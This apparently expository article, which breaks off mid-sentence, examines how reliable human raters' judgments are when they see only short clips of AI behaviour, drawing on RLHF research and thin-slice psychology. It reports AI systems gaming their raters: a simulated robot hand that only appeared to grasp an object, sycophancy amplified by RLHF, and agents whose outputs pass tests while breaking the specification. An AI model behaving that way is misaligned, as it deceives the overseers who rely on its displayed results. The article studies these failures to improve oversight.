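# Which human judgments stay reliable when people see only a snapshot of behaviour

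## Feedback queries and what makes a judgment reliable

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments of what those systems do. A person says whether some behaviour was good, or which of two attempts was better, and an algorithm adjusts the system toward behaviour that people approve of. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people judging usually see only part of the behaviour, such as a video frame, a clip of a second or two, or one reply from a long conversation. How far developers can trust their judgments depends on what that part leaves out.

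The video game Pong gives a simple case. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that one way of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so that the same volley went on and on. Suppose someone has to judge this agent. A single frame shows a paddle at some height and a ball somewhere on the court. It does not even show which way the ball is moving, so no sensible verdict is possible. Two seconds of video show the paddle meeting the ball cleanly, and the verdict is favourable. The whole game shows an agent that never wins a point. (Short clips did not cause the fault. It appeared when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and none later.)

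A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run, such as all the turns of one conversation with a chatbot. An *isolated state* is one moment shown alone. A *clip* is a short continuous piece of a trajectory, which machine-learning papers call a segment and psychologists call a thin slice. A *snapshot* is either an isolated state or a clip, shown without the rest of the trajectory.

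The same thing happens with agents that write software. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built test cases by altering working programs and keeping only the changes that the existing tests missed. In one example, the altered program gives credit for answers with a similar meaning, although the specification requires an exact match. A person who saw only the last minute of such a run, with every test passing, would have no reason to object.

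### How a judgment becomes training

A *feedback query* asks a person, called a *rater*, for one judgment. It consists of the material, the question and the permitted answers. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters two clips of one to two seconds each. Raters could prefer either clip, call them equal, or say that the two were impossible to compare. Most answers took three to five seconds. Current queries can be more specific. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) tests AI-generated video worlds, and each of its queries covers a single quality, such as whether a building keeps its layout and roof when the camera returns to it. A guide lists what to attend to and what to ignore, and raters can answer "A better", "tie", "B better" or "cannot judge".

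Three processes then run at the same time. The agent acts and produces trajectories, raters compare pairs of clips from those trajectories, and a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts raters' judgments, learns from their answers. The agent trains to score well on the reward model's predictions. The reward model extends a few judgments to much more behaviour that nobody watched. Raters in the 2017 experiments saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

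The link between clips and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The reward model assigns a number to every step of a clip. Write $R_1$ for the sum over clip 1 and $R_2$ for the sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small:

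$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

added up over all comparisons. Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the rater chose clip 1 and 0 if the rater chose clip 2, with $\mu_2$ the reverse. A tie sets both to one half, and pairs that the rater could not compare drop out.

Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 2.0 and clip 2 a total of 1.0. Then $P(1 \succ 2)$ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the rater chose clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chose clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next adjustment lowers the rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. Only the totals enter the formula, so a single answer doesn't show which moment in the clip led the rater to prefer it. The network has to learn that from many other comparisons.

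To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71.

### Random errors and shared errors

That allowance covers independent errors. Suppose clip 1 is better and each rater independently gets it wrong 30% of the time. Over many labels, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose clip 1, which is 0.7. $R_1$ is then higher than $R_2$ by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The gap is smaller than careful raters would have produced, but the order is right. A majority vote of nine such raters is correct 90% of the time.

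If something in the footage makes the worse clip look better, so that 70% of raters choose it, the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. The reward model scores the worse clip 0.85 higher, and a majority vote of nine raters is wrong 90% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Experiments support the first half of this fairly well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed about a third of 300,000 preference labels. Learning still followed the same trend, though the fit was looser, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with half its labels randomised still scored 0.76 on a standard benchmark, where chance is 0.5.

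Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives reasons for more caution. Wu swapped the labels on a public set of chatbot comparisons at rates from 0 to 50%. At 30%, the smaller of two reward models still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. But its average margin between preferred and rejected replies had already halved when about 16% of labels were swapped (33% for the larger model), and accuracy, which developers usually watch, barely reflected this early damage. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real raters presumably make most of their errors on close calls, so tests that spread errors evenly probably understate the damage.

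Direct comparisons of random and systematic error come mostly from outside preference learning. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) found that systematic mistakes in outlining heart ultrasound images hurt a trained model more than random ones did. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model working on multi-digit problems coped with random labels in up to 80% of its data, but did worse on its own biased output than on randomised data of similar accuracy. These results support the principle that systematic error does more harm than random error, but they don't measure how much more when the errors come from human raters.

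Some shared errors are harmless. If every rater overrates both clips by the same amount, the errors cancel, because the formula depends only on the difference. Errors that favour one kind of behaviour do cause harm, and training enlarges them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. The idealised version of training they analyse multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the mistake in one reply out of ten, and raters' bias has given agreement the 0.85 advantage from before. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to 21% with $\beta$ = 1 and to 59% with $\beta$ = 3.

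Researchers have not settled how often ordinary training exploits raters' weaknesses in this way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in that study's code, and the effect did not appear when they corrected one of its experiments.

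### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a judgment is across raters, occasions or clips. *Validity* is how well the judgment matches what it is meant to measure. Random error lowers reliability, and a developer can detect it by asking twice, but error shared across judgments can leave reliability unchanged.

Agreement between raters is the usual first check. Raw percentages flatter, since two people tossing coins over two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa takes that luck out:

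$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agreed and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If each picks the first report half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.214 / 0.5, or 0.43. The paper's own average over pairs of experts is 0.41, which by convention counts as moderate. Kappa can also collapse when agreement looks superb. Two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but both gave the same answer so often that chance predicted 97.77%, and kappa came out at −0.01. They may or may not agree about the rare exceptions, and the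 exceptions are often the reason for asking.

Averaging several raters can make up for low agreement between single raters if their errors are independent. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) had people rate chatbot replies and found a reliability of 0.24 for one rater reading text. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters as $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one rater. For nine raters this gives 0.74, which is what the researchers got.

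A second check is to show the same rater the same material again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small. Other judgments hold up better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), ratings of the similarity between two replies changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale after a delay, even with the order reversed.

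Changes of mind can also be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data on harmful content, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were purely random, most of those verdicts should not have changed.

Psychologists who study brief recordings of people have developed further checks for clips, which Murphy and Hall (2021) review in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*. One is whether different clips of the same person give similar results. When Hall and colleagues had raters judge rapport in three separate minutes of a 15-minute medical interview, the three sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.82. Another check, *slice-whole validity*, is how closely a measure taken from a clip agrees with the same measure taken from the whole trajectory, for example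 smiles counted in one minute against smiles counted in all fifteen.

Predicting a later outcome is a separate matter, because the outcome is something other than the behaviour in the clip. In an invented example from Murphy and Hall, five minutes of eye contact correlate at 0.30 with how likeable observers find someone, and one minute correlates at 0.26. The researcher must then decide whether the saved labour justifies the weaker correlation. Murphy and Hall use "predict" loosely, to include outcomes that don't come afterwards. The definitions also apply to AI agents, but the numbers don't, because people are fairly consistent across situations and we can't assume that agents are.

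None of these checks detects an error that all the raters share. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the raters saw the scene from one angle and could not tell the difference. Ten raters would have approved with a kappa near 1, and approved again the following week. The full trajectory from that camera would also have misled them, so slice-whole validity would have looked excellent. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

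The mismatch can also lie in the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will be measuring something the developer did not ask for. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, for example, the raters who read replies as text were reliable as a group, and so was a second group who heard the same replies read aloud (0.81 for the average of about nine raters). But the two groups picked the same winner for 53 of 100 prompts, so at most one group can have been measuring the quality of the replies apart from their delivery.

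### Why raters see snapshots at all

Showing raters everything would remove one source of error, but researchers have long avoided it because it takes too much of the raters' time. OpenAI's simulated robot learned a backflip from less than an hour of a rater's time, although it went through about 70 hours of experience. Psychologists cut recordings into slices for much the same reason.

Viewing everything a current agent does is often impractical. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, launched 79 subordinate agents and generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 650 hours to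 read it all. Pilditch and colleagues note that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts.

People who see the whole record still miss errors. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants with a full list of an agent's steps overlooked small errors that mattered. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks and so missed silent defects while feeling confident. A designer who can show raters more still has to work out what they can judge from it.

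## Which qualities can be judged from a short clip

How much a stranger can tell from a brief recording of someone depends heavily on the quality being judged, though the best-known result in this field is a single average. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 independent results from 44 studies. In each study, raters saw, heard or read no more than five minutes of a person's behaviour. The researchers then compared the raters' impressions with something they had established separately, such as whether the speaker was lying, whether a patient was depressed or how a supervisor rated a therapist.

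The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and individual results ranged from 0.10 to 0.87. Longer observation did not seem to help. The seven results from clips under 30 seconds averaged 0.33 and the four from clips of four to five minutes averaged 0.45, but there was no significant trend across clip lengths.

### What 0.39 means for a single judgment

Ambady and Rosenthal translate a correlation of 0.39 into correct classifications "nearly 70%" of the time with a clip, against about 30% without one. These figures come from adding half the correlation to 50% and subtracting it from 50%, which gives 69.5% and 30.5%. But someone who sorts people into an upper and a lower half without seeing a clip will be right 50% of the time, so 30.5% is not the accuracy to expect from guessing.

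For feedback queries, it is more useful to know how often a rater would put two people in the right order. If ratings and true scores both follow a bell curve, the probability is

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

which for $r$ = 0.39 is 63%.

Even that is too generous for one rater. Ambady and Rosenthal define accuracy as the match between the outcome and the judges' pooled opinion, and the median study had 37 judges. If single raters correlate with each other at $\rho$, one rater's correlation with the outcome is

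$$r_{\text{one}} = r_{\text{group}} \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of raters in the group. With 37 raters and a $\rho$ of 0.24, a typical value in the study of teachers described next, 0.39 shrinks to about 0.20. One rater would then order 56% of pairs correctly. This is a rough estimate, since agreement varied from study to study, but a developer who collects one label per comparison should have the lower figure in mind.

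### Teachers seen for a few seconds

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) showed nine students three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers. The students, who did not know the teachers, rated them on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and honesty. The combined rating correlated at 0.76 with the evaluations that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. For 13 high school teachers, the combined rating correlated at 0.68 with a principal's ratings.

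The researchers then showed new raters the same clips cut to five seconds and to two. Across both groups of teachers, the correlations were 0.72 for ten-second clips, 0.46 for five seconds and 0.54 for two seconds. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 13 teachers is a very small sample. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.76 from 13 people is compatible with a true value between 0.36 and 0.92, and the 0.44 from the university teachers' five-second clips is compatible with one between −0.15 and 0.80. The study shows that a few seconds of silent video can carry a good deal of information, but it can't establish that two seconds are as good as ten.

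The raters also agreed much more about some qualities than others. In ratings of the university teachers, the reliability of a single rater was 0.46 for "enthusiastic" and 0.15 for "honest".

### Two objections to the 1992 result

Murphy and Hall object that the 1992 comparison of clip lengths was made across different studies. The studies with short clips differed from those with long ones in whom they filmed and what they tried to predict. For instance, one used about 3.5 seconds of behaviour to tell types of families apart, and another used five minutes to detect lies. If the short-clip studies happened to involve easier judgments, the average would not show any benefit of length. A fair test varies the length and holds everything else constant. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* did this with five sets of recordings. It reports some loss of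 predictive validity when one minute was used instead of five, but relatively little for five of six behaviours when the first two minutes were used.

Their other objection is that the 1992 correlations measure prediction rather than accuracy. When raters judge a doctor's tone of voice and the researcher correlates their ratings with patients' satisfaction, a high correlation shows that tone helps predict satisfaction, but not that the raters' judgments were correct. The objection is weaker for the 16 results on deception, where raters usually judged honesty and the researchers knew who was lying. Those results averaged 0.31, lower than the 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for social ones, but not significantly.

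A developer who asks raters whether a reply is truthful needs them to judge truthfulness itself accurately. If the developer only wanted to predict truthfulness, ratings of any trait that correlates with it would be enough.

### Differences between qualities

Some qualities are behaviours that an observer can count. Murphy and Hall describe an analysis of four studies in which observers coded slices of 30 seconds or a minute from conversations of five to nine minutes. A person who looked at the other speaker a lot in one slice tended to do so in the rest. Nodding and smiling were also reasonably consistent, but speaking time in one slice was a poor predictor of speaking time in any other. Presumably this is because people take turns, so someone may spend one slice telling a story and another listening to one.

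A rater's overall impression of gaze, gestures, nods and smiles is nearly as good as a count. *How Long?* (Murphy, Ruben and colleagues, 2025) compared counts, timings and nine-point impression ratings of these behaviours in five sets of recordings. Different measures of the same behaviour correlated at 0.51 to 0.85, except that counts and ratings of nods correlated at only 0.30 among people who wore face masks and addressed a virtual audience.

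Judging what someone is like takes an extra step of inference, and the differences here are larger. In *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall used five-minute recordings of 30 students, each getting acquainted with another student. The 334 raters each watched ten of the students, for between five seconds and the full five minutes. The researchers compared personality ratings with questionnaires filled in by the students, their friends and their parents, and intelligence ratings with a written test. The figures below are averages of individual raters' correlations, so they need no correction for pooling.

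| Quality | 5 s | 20 s | 60 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Negative emotion | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Positive emotion | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

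Raters can judge extraversion within seconds, and they do much better with 20 seconds than with five. After five minutes, a rater would order 69% of pairs correctly by the formula above. For agreeableness, the five-minute figure is 57%, and raters did no better than chance after five seconds. For negative emotion and intelligence, raters were about as accurate after five seconds as after five minutes.

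Only 24 raters saw the full five minutes, so the last column is the least certain. Trained observers scored the students' emotions from the same videos, so the two emotion rows partly measure agreement between two sets of viewers. The personality scores came from people who knew the students outside the laboratory, so matching them is a harder test.

How accurately people judge emotions also depends on whether the expression is posed or spontaneous. Murphy and Hall report that people recognise posed expressions of basic emotions very accurately in a fifth of a second. Spontaneous expressions can be hard to judge even with much more time. Someone posing anger is trying to make it recognisable, while someone who is annoyed may be trying to hide it.

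Most of this research uses video. Murphy and Hall know of only one study that varied the length of written material. Readers judged college students' personalities from portions of two-page personal narratives. More text improved judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness. For neuroticism, readers were less accurate with the whole narrative than with any shorter portion from its beginning, because the final fifth gave them no useful information about that trait.

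#### Mothers and deaf children at play

The clearest counterexample is *Thin slice sampling of video footage for mother/child interaction*, by James, Wadnerkar and colleagues. They coded 18 minutes from each of seven play sessions frame by frame and measured how often certain behaviours of mother and child occurred close together. Murphy and Hall, who describe the children as deaf, report that the researchers concluded three-minute slices would have led to considerably different findings. Six-minute slices also differed significantly from the full sessions, according to *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* (Burgess, Costantini and colleagues, 2023).

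A measure like this is fragile because it depends on one behaviour occurring in response to another, which is much rarer than either behaviour alone. Suppose a child looks up 30 times in 18 minutes, and the mother speaks straight afterwards 18 times and stays silent 12 times. The odds of her speaking after a look are 18 to 12, or 1.5. If the odds at other moments are 0.5, the odds ratio, the measure that James and colleagues used, is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. A typical three-minute slice contains five looks, three of them followed by speech, and gives the same ratio. But if four of the five looks are followed by speech, the ratio is 8, and if only two are, it is 1.3.

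James and colleagues also differed from most researchers who use slices in that they wanted to describe individual families. Correlations across many people only require that the order stays roughly the same, so a method can rank a hundred people tolerably and still misdescribe any one of them. A developer who needs to judge one particular agent has a purpose closer to that of James and colleagues.

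Burgess and colleagues compared slices of one to four minutes with full five-minute sessions of 56 parent-infant pairs. The shorter slices were adequate for many measures, but the amount of footage needed varied considerably between behaviours.

### Lies

Most of the evidence suggests that showing raters longer recordings would not help them detect lies. *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection* describes an experiment in which 262 people judged 12 speakers from clips of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 seconds, or from the full recordings. Their ability to tell liars from truth-tellers did not differ significantly between the lengths, though with seven groups of about 37 people, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?* (Albrechtsen, 2007) reports that people detected deception better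 when they judged intuitively. One of its two experiments encouraged intuitive judging by showing three five-second clips instead of a three-minute statement.

Judgments of deception have little accuracy to lose when clips are short. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 judges and found that they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned toward believing people. This need not conflict with the 1992 correlation of 0.31, since a score pooled across judges can separate lies from truths moderately well even when each judge does barely better than chance.

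A majority vote would make judgments of lies less accurate. If nine raters judge independently at those rates, the majority will be right about 75% of truths but only 43% of lies.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found clear evidence that people detect lies poorly mainly because liars give few signs, rather than because people look for the wrong ones, such as averted eyes. The signs that people associate with lying overlap substantially with the real ones, but the real ones are weak. This would also explain why longer clips do not help much. The paper concludes that making liars and truth-tellers behave differently improves detection more than teaching judges which signs are valid.

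### Agreement without accuracy

People often form the same impression of a face, but their agreement establishes only that the impression is reliable, not that it is right. In their 1993 paper, Ambady and Rosenthal followed a common convention in personality research and counted consensus among raters as one form of accuracy, alongside the match with an outside measure.

Ambady and Rosenthal's 1992 review reports that people see adults with babyish faces as more honest, naive, warm and kind than adults with mature faces, and that convicted adults with babyish faces have received lighter sentences. These findings don't establish that baby-faced adults are more honest, though Ambady and Rosenthal allow that such stereotypes might be partly true, or that people might grow into what others expect of them. Where researchers have measured accuracy, it tends to be low. Carney and colleagues cite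 an analysis in which single observers' guesses at intelligence from faces correlated with measured intelligence at 0.19. With that correlation, an observer would correctly pick the more intelligent of two people 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Appearance may matter most when raters have little else to go on. In *The Effects of First Impressions on Predicting Honesty Outcomes Using Audiovisual Integration*, first impressions of a speaker's trustworthiness predicted how honest raters later judged the speaker to be, but only when they judged honesty from shorter clips. Research on lies suggests that longer clips might weaken the influence of first impressions without making raters any better at telling who is honest.

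Looks do not explain everything, however. In the 1993 study, two further raters scored each teacher's attractiveness from a still image, and controlling for these scores lowered the correlation for the university teachers only from 0.76 to 0.74. One limitation of the study is that the students' evaluations were themselves impressions, formed over a semester of watching the same gestures and expressions. Ambady and Rosenthal cite evidence that such evaluations go along with how much students learn, but the clips predicted learning only indirectly, through the evaluations.

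### Three conditions for a readable quality

Murphy and Hall advise researchers to consider how observable, frequent and consistent a behaviour is before relying on short clips.

People can judge a quality well from a short clip only if the clip contains signs that differ between cases where the quality is present and cases where it is absent. Lies are hard to detect because the signs are weak. A babyish face is easy to see, but there is little evidence that it goes with honesty. The situation also has to give the quality a chance to show. Murphy and Hall mention a study of preschoolers in which the reliability of personality judgments varied with the task, such as unwrapping an empty box or telling a story. Agreeableness may have been judged so poorly in Carney and colleagues' recordings partly because two students who have just met have good reason to be pleasant.

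The behaviour also has to be *frequent*, or most clips will miss it. If it happens at random moments, $\lambda$ times a minute on average, a clip of $t$ minutes contains at least one instance with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. A one-minute clip has an 86% chance of showing a behaviour that happens twice a minute, and a 10% chance of showing one that happens every ten minutes. A two-second clip has only a 0.3% chance of showing the rarer behaviour. Murphy and Hall give crossed arms as an example of a behaviour that may be too rare for short clips to represent well.

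Finally, it has to be *consistent* over time, so that one clip resembles the next. Speaking time is visible and frequent but fails here.

More footage can make up for signs that are infrequent or inconsistent, because it adds instances and averages over changes. It helps much less when the signs are hard to see. If judgments stay poor however long the clips are, as with lies, the designer should suspect that the signs are missing, and change the material or the question. Working out the best clip length is only worthwhile for qualities that meet the first condition, visibility.

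### Qualities that developers ask about

The three conditions come from research on people, and applying them to AI systems is mostly inference. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that people read anger or dominance quickly because this helped their ancestors survive. If so, the skill may not extend to robot arms or paragraphs of text. Their 1992 results offer slight support for this. Raters who saw a face and body reached an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for raters who read transcripts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

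**Tone** should be among the easiest qualities to judge, because nearly every sentence carries it and a rater needs no outside information to notice that a reply is curt. But tone may change over a long conversation, so a rater who has seen one reply can describe that reply better than the chatbot in general. If developers have trained a chatbot toward wording that people like, its warmth is also more like a posed smile than a spontaneous one. Raters will recognise it easily, but it tells them little about anything else. These points are all inferences. The closest test is Broukhim and colleagues' comparison of people who read replies with people who heard them. The two groups often preferred different replies. The study measured overall preference, not tone, but it suggests that raters should receive replies in the same form as users.

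**Physical smoothness.** A jerky movement is visible without special knowledge, and in walking or running it recurs with every stride. Smoothness is less consistent when a robot changes activity, for instance when it stops walking and picks something up. AI training provides some evidence that people can extract useful information about movement from clips of a second or two, because Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned to move from raters' answers about such clips. But this tested the whole training method, not how closely ratings of smoothness in a clip match ratings of the full run.

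**Factual accuracy** is hard to judge from a short clip because a false claim can be worded just like a true one. Many replies contain several factual claims, so there is usually something to check, but raters can spot an error only if they know the subject or can look it up. A source document or search tool should therefore help more than a longer excerpt, which adds claims but no way to check them. Accuracy on one topic also may not carry over to another, as a chatbot that is right about chemistry may be wrong about a bus timetable. These points are also inferences, though they fit the user studies in which people missed an agent's errors even with the full record.

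Honesty looks like the worst candidate for judging from a short clip. A rater has to decide both whether a statement is true and whether the system had information to the contrary, and the reply alone rarely settles the second question. People detect only 47% of lies when they can watch a human speaker, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with text. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59) and with ambivalence (0.49). A chatbot that admits it is unsure could therefore seem less honest than one that confidently states a falsehood, though no experiment described here has tested this on chatbots. The same research suggests making the difference between honest and dishonest replies visible. For example, if a coding agent reports that every test passed, a rater who also has the test log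 can compare the two.

**Task success** often depends on a few moments, so a short clip may contain no evidence of it. In Pong, for instance, points are so rare that most two-second clips do not include one. Raters can also misjudge success when they cannot see clearly what happened, as with OpenAI's simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. That case is well documented, but it does not show how often such errors occur, and it involves a result that a rater could in principle see. Many other results, such as whether a program handles an unusual input correctly, do not appear on the screen until someone tests for them.

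## How long clips should be and how many are needed

When raters can see the quality in question, the designer still has to divide the raters' time between longer clips, more clips and clips from better places in the trajectory, all of which can improve a judgment. The best-known choice in AI training is the one- to two-second clip that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

### Frames, clips and whole runs

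"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari video games. Most raters were contractors. They read a description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, which took between 30 minutes and five hours for each task. With 700 comparisons, or 35 minutes of footage, the robots learned nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Human answers were typically only slightly less useful than error-free ones.

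Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average. But the tasks were different, so this doesn't show which method uses people's time better.

When the researchers used single frames instead of clips, the robots did much worse with the same number of comparisons. The researchers concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

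The curves behind the single-frame result come from synthetic labels. A program answered each query by comparing the total true reward in the two clips, so nobody had to interpret a still image. The curves therefore show that an answer about a clip gives the reward model more information than an answer about a frame, but not how well people judge frames. The test also left out the Atari games, because their reward model needed several consecutive frames as input.

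In games where points are rare, clips work better than single steps partly because they produce fewer ties. If points come at random, on average once every 50 steps, two single steps will both contain no points 96% of the time, compared with 36% for two 25-step clips. Fewer ties can't be the main reason for the result with the robots, because their rewards depended on things like speed and position and so varied from step to step. More fundamentally, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that if raters judge only by the rewards inside a clip, even unlimited answers about single steps may not reveal what the agent should aim for.

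### When judging time starts to rise

The evidence about people is less detailed. Christiano and colleagues report that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a short clip. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held.

An example with invented numbers shows why that makes sense. Suppose an answer takes three seconds for clips of up to 1.5 seconds, and twice the clip's length for longer ones.

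| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 |
| 1.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 |
| 4.5 s | 9 s | 400 |

Cutting the clips from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 removes two-thirds of the footage and saves no time. Lengthening them to 4.5 seconds cuts the number of answers to a third, and each answer won't be three times as informative, because longer clips are less informative per frame. The best length is therefore 1.5 seconds, where judging time begins to rise. If every answer also takes a second to enter, the best length may be somewhat greater, because longer clips leave fewer answers to enter.

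The rule gets the most information out of an hour of rating, provided that the clips contain what raters need. But it is based on how long people take, and people can be quick and wrong. For example, OpenAI's robot hand appeared to grasp an object without doing so, and raters who watched it had no reason to hesitate.

The best length also depends on what raters already know. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari raters to play each game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. This replaces some of the time raters would otherwise spend working out each clip. For other material, a designer can time a few raters on clips of several lengths and look for the length at which rating times begin to rise.

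#### Qbert

In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies and the edge. An agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level, while one trained with synthetic labels eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

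This explanation is plausible because the synthetic labels were also about short clips, so the clips contained enough information and the difficulty must have come from the human answers. But the human result is from a single run, and the researchers also mention labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling pace as possible reasons why human labels did worse on Atari games. They report no run with longer Qbert clips, which would have tested the explanation directly.

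#### Events that a clip cuts in half

Short clips can also begin or end partway through an event. The Atari instructions told raters to treat a clip as average if it began after the agent had died, and as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the death. Two clips that start a fraction of a second apart could therefore get very different ratings.

When behaviour takes time to unfold, clips should be a good deal longer than the behaviour. If a robot takes 1.5 seconds to stumble and recover, and a rater has to see all of it to judge it, a two-second clip is enough only when the stumble begins in the first half-second. Twenty such clips contain 40 seconds of footage, but the stumble could begin in only 10 of those seconds and still be shown in full. With four ten-second clips, which also contain 40 seconds, it could begin in 34 of them.

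### How many clips

The Spearman-Brown formula, introduced earlier for raters, also works for clips. The average score from $n$ clips has a reliability of $R = nr / (1 + (n-1)r)$, where $r$ is now the typical correlation between scores from two clips, measured across a group of people or agents. If $r$ is 0.40, averaging three clips gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and averaging six gives 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.80.

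In *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*, Murphy, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2015) applied the formula to 30- to 60-second slices of conversations and job interviews. Slices correlated at about 0.60 for time spent looking at the other person, 0.40 for nods and 0.25 for speaking time.

| Behaviour | 1 slice | 3 slices | 6 slices | 12 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
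| Gaze | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nods | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Speaking time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

So a researcher who wants a reliability of 0.80 needs three slices for gaze, six for nods and twelve for speaking time. Turned around, the formula gives the number of clips for any target:

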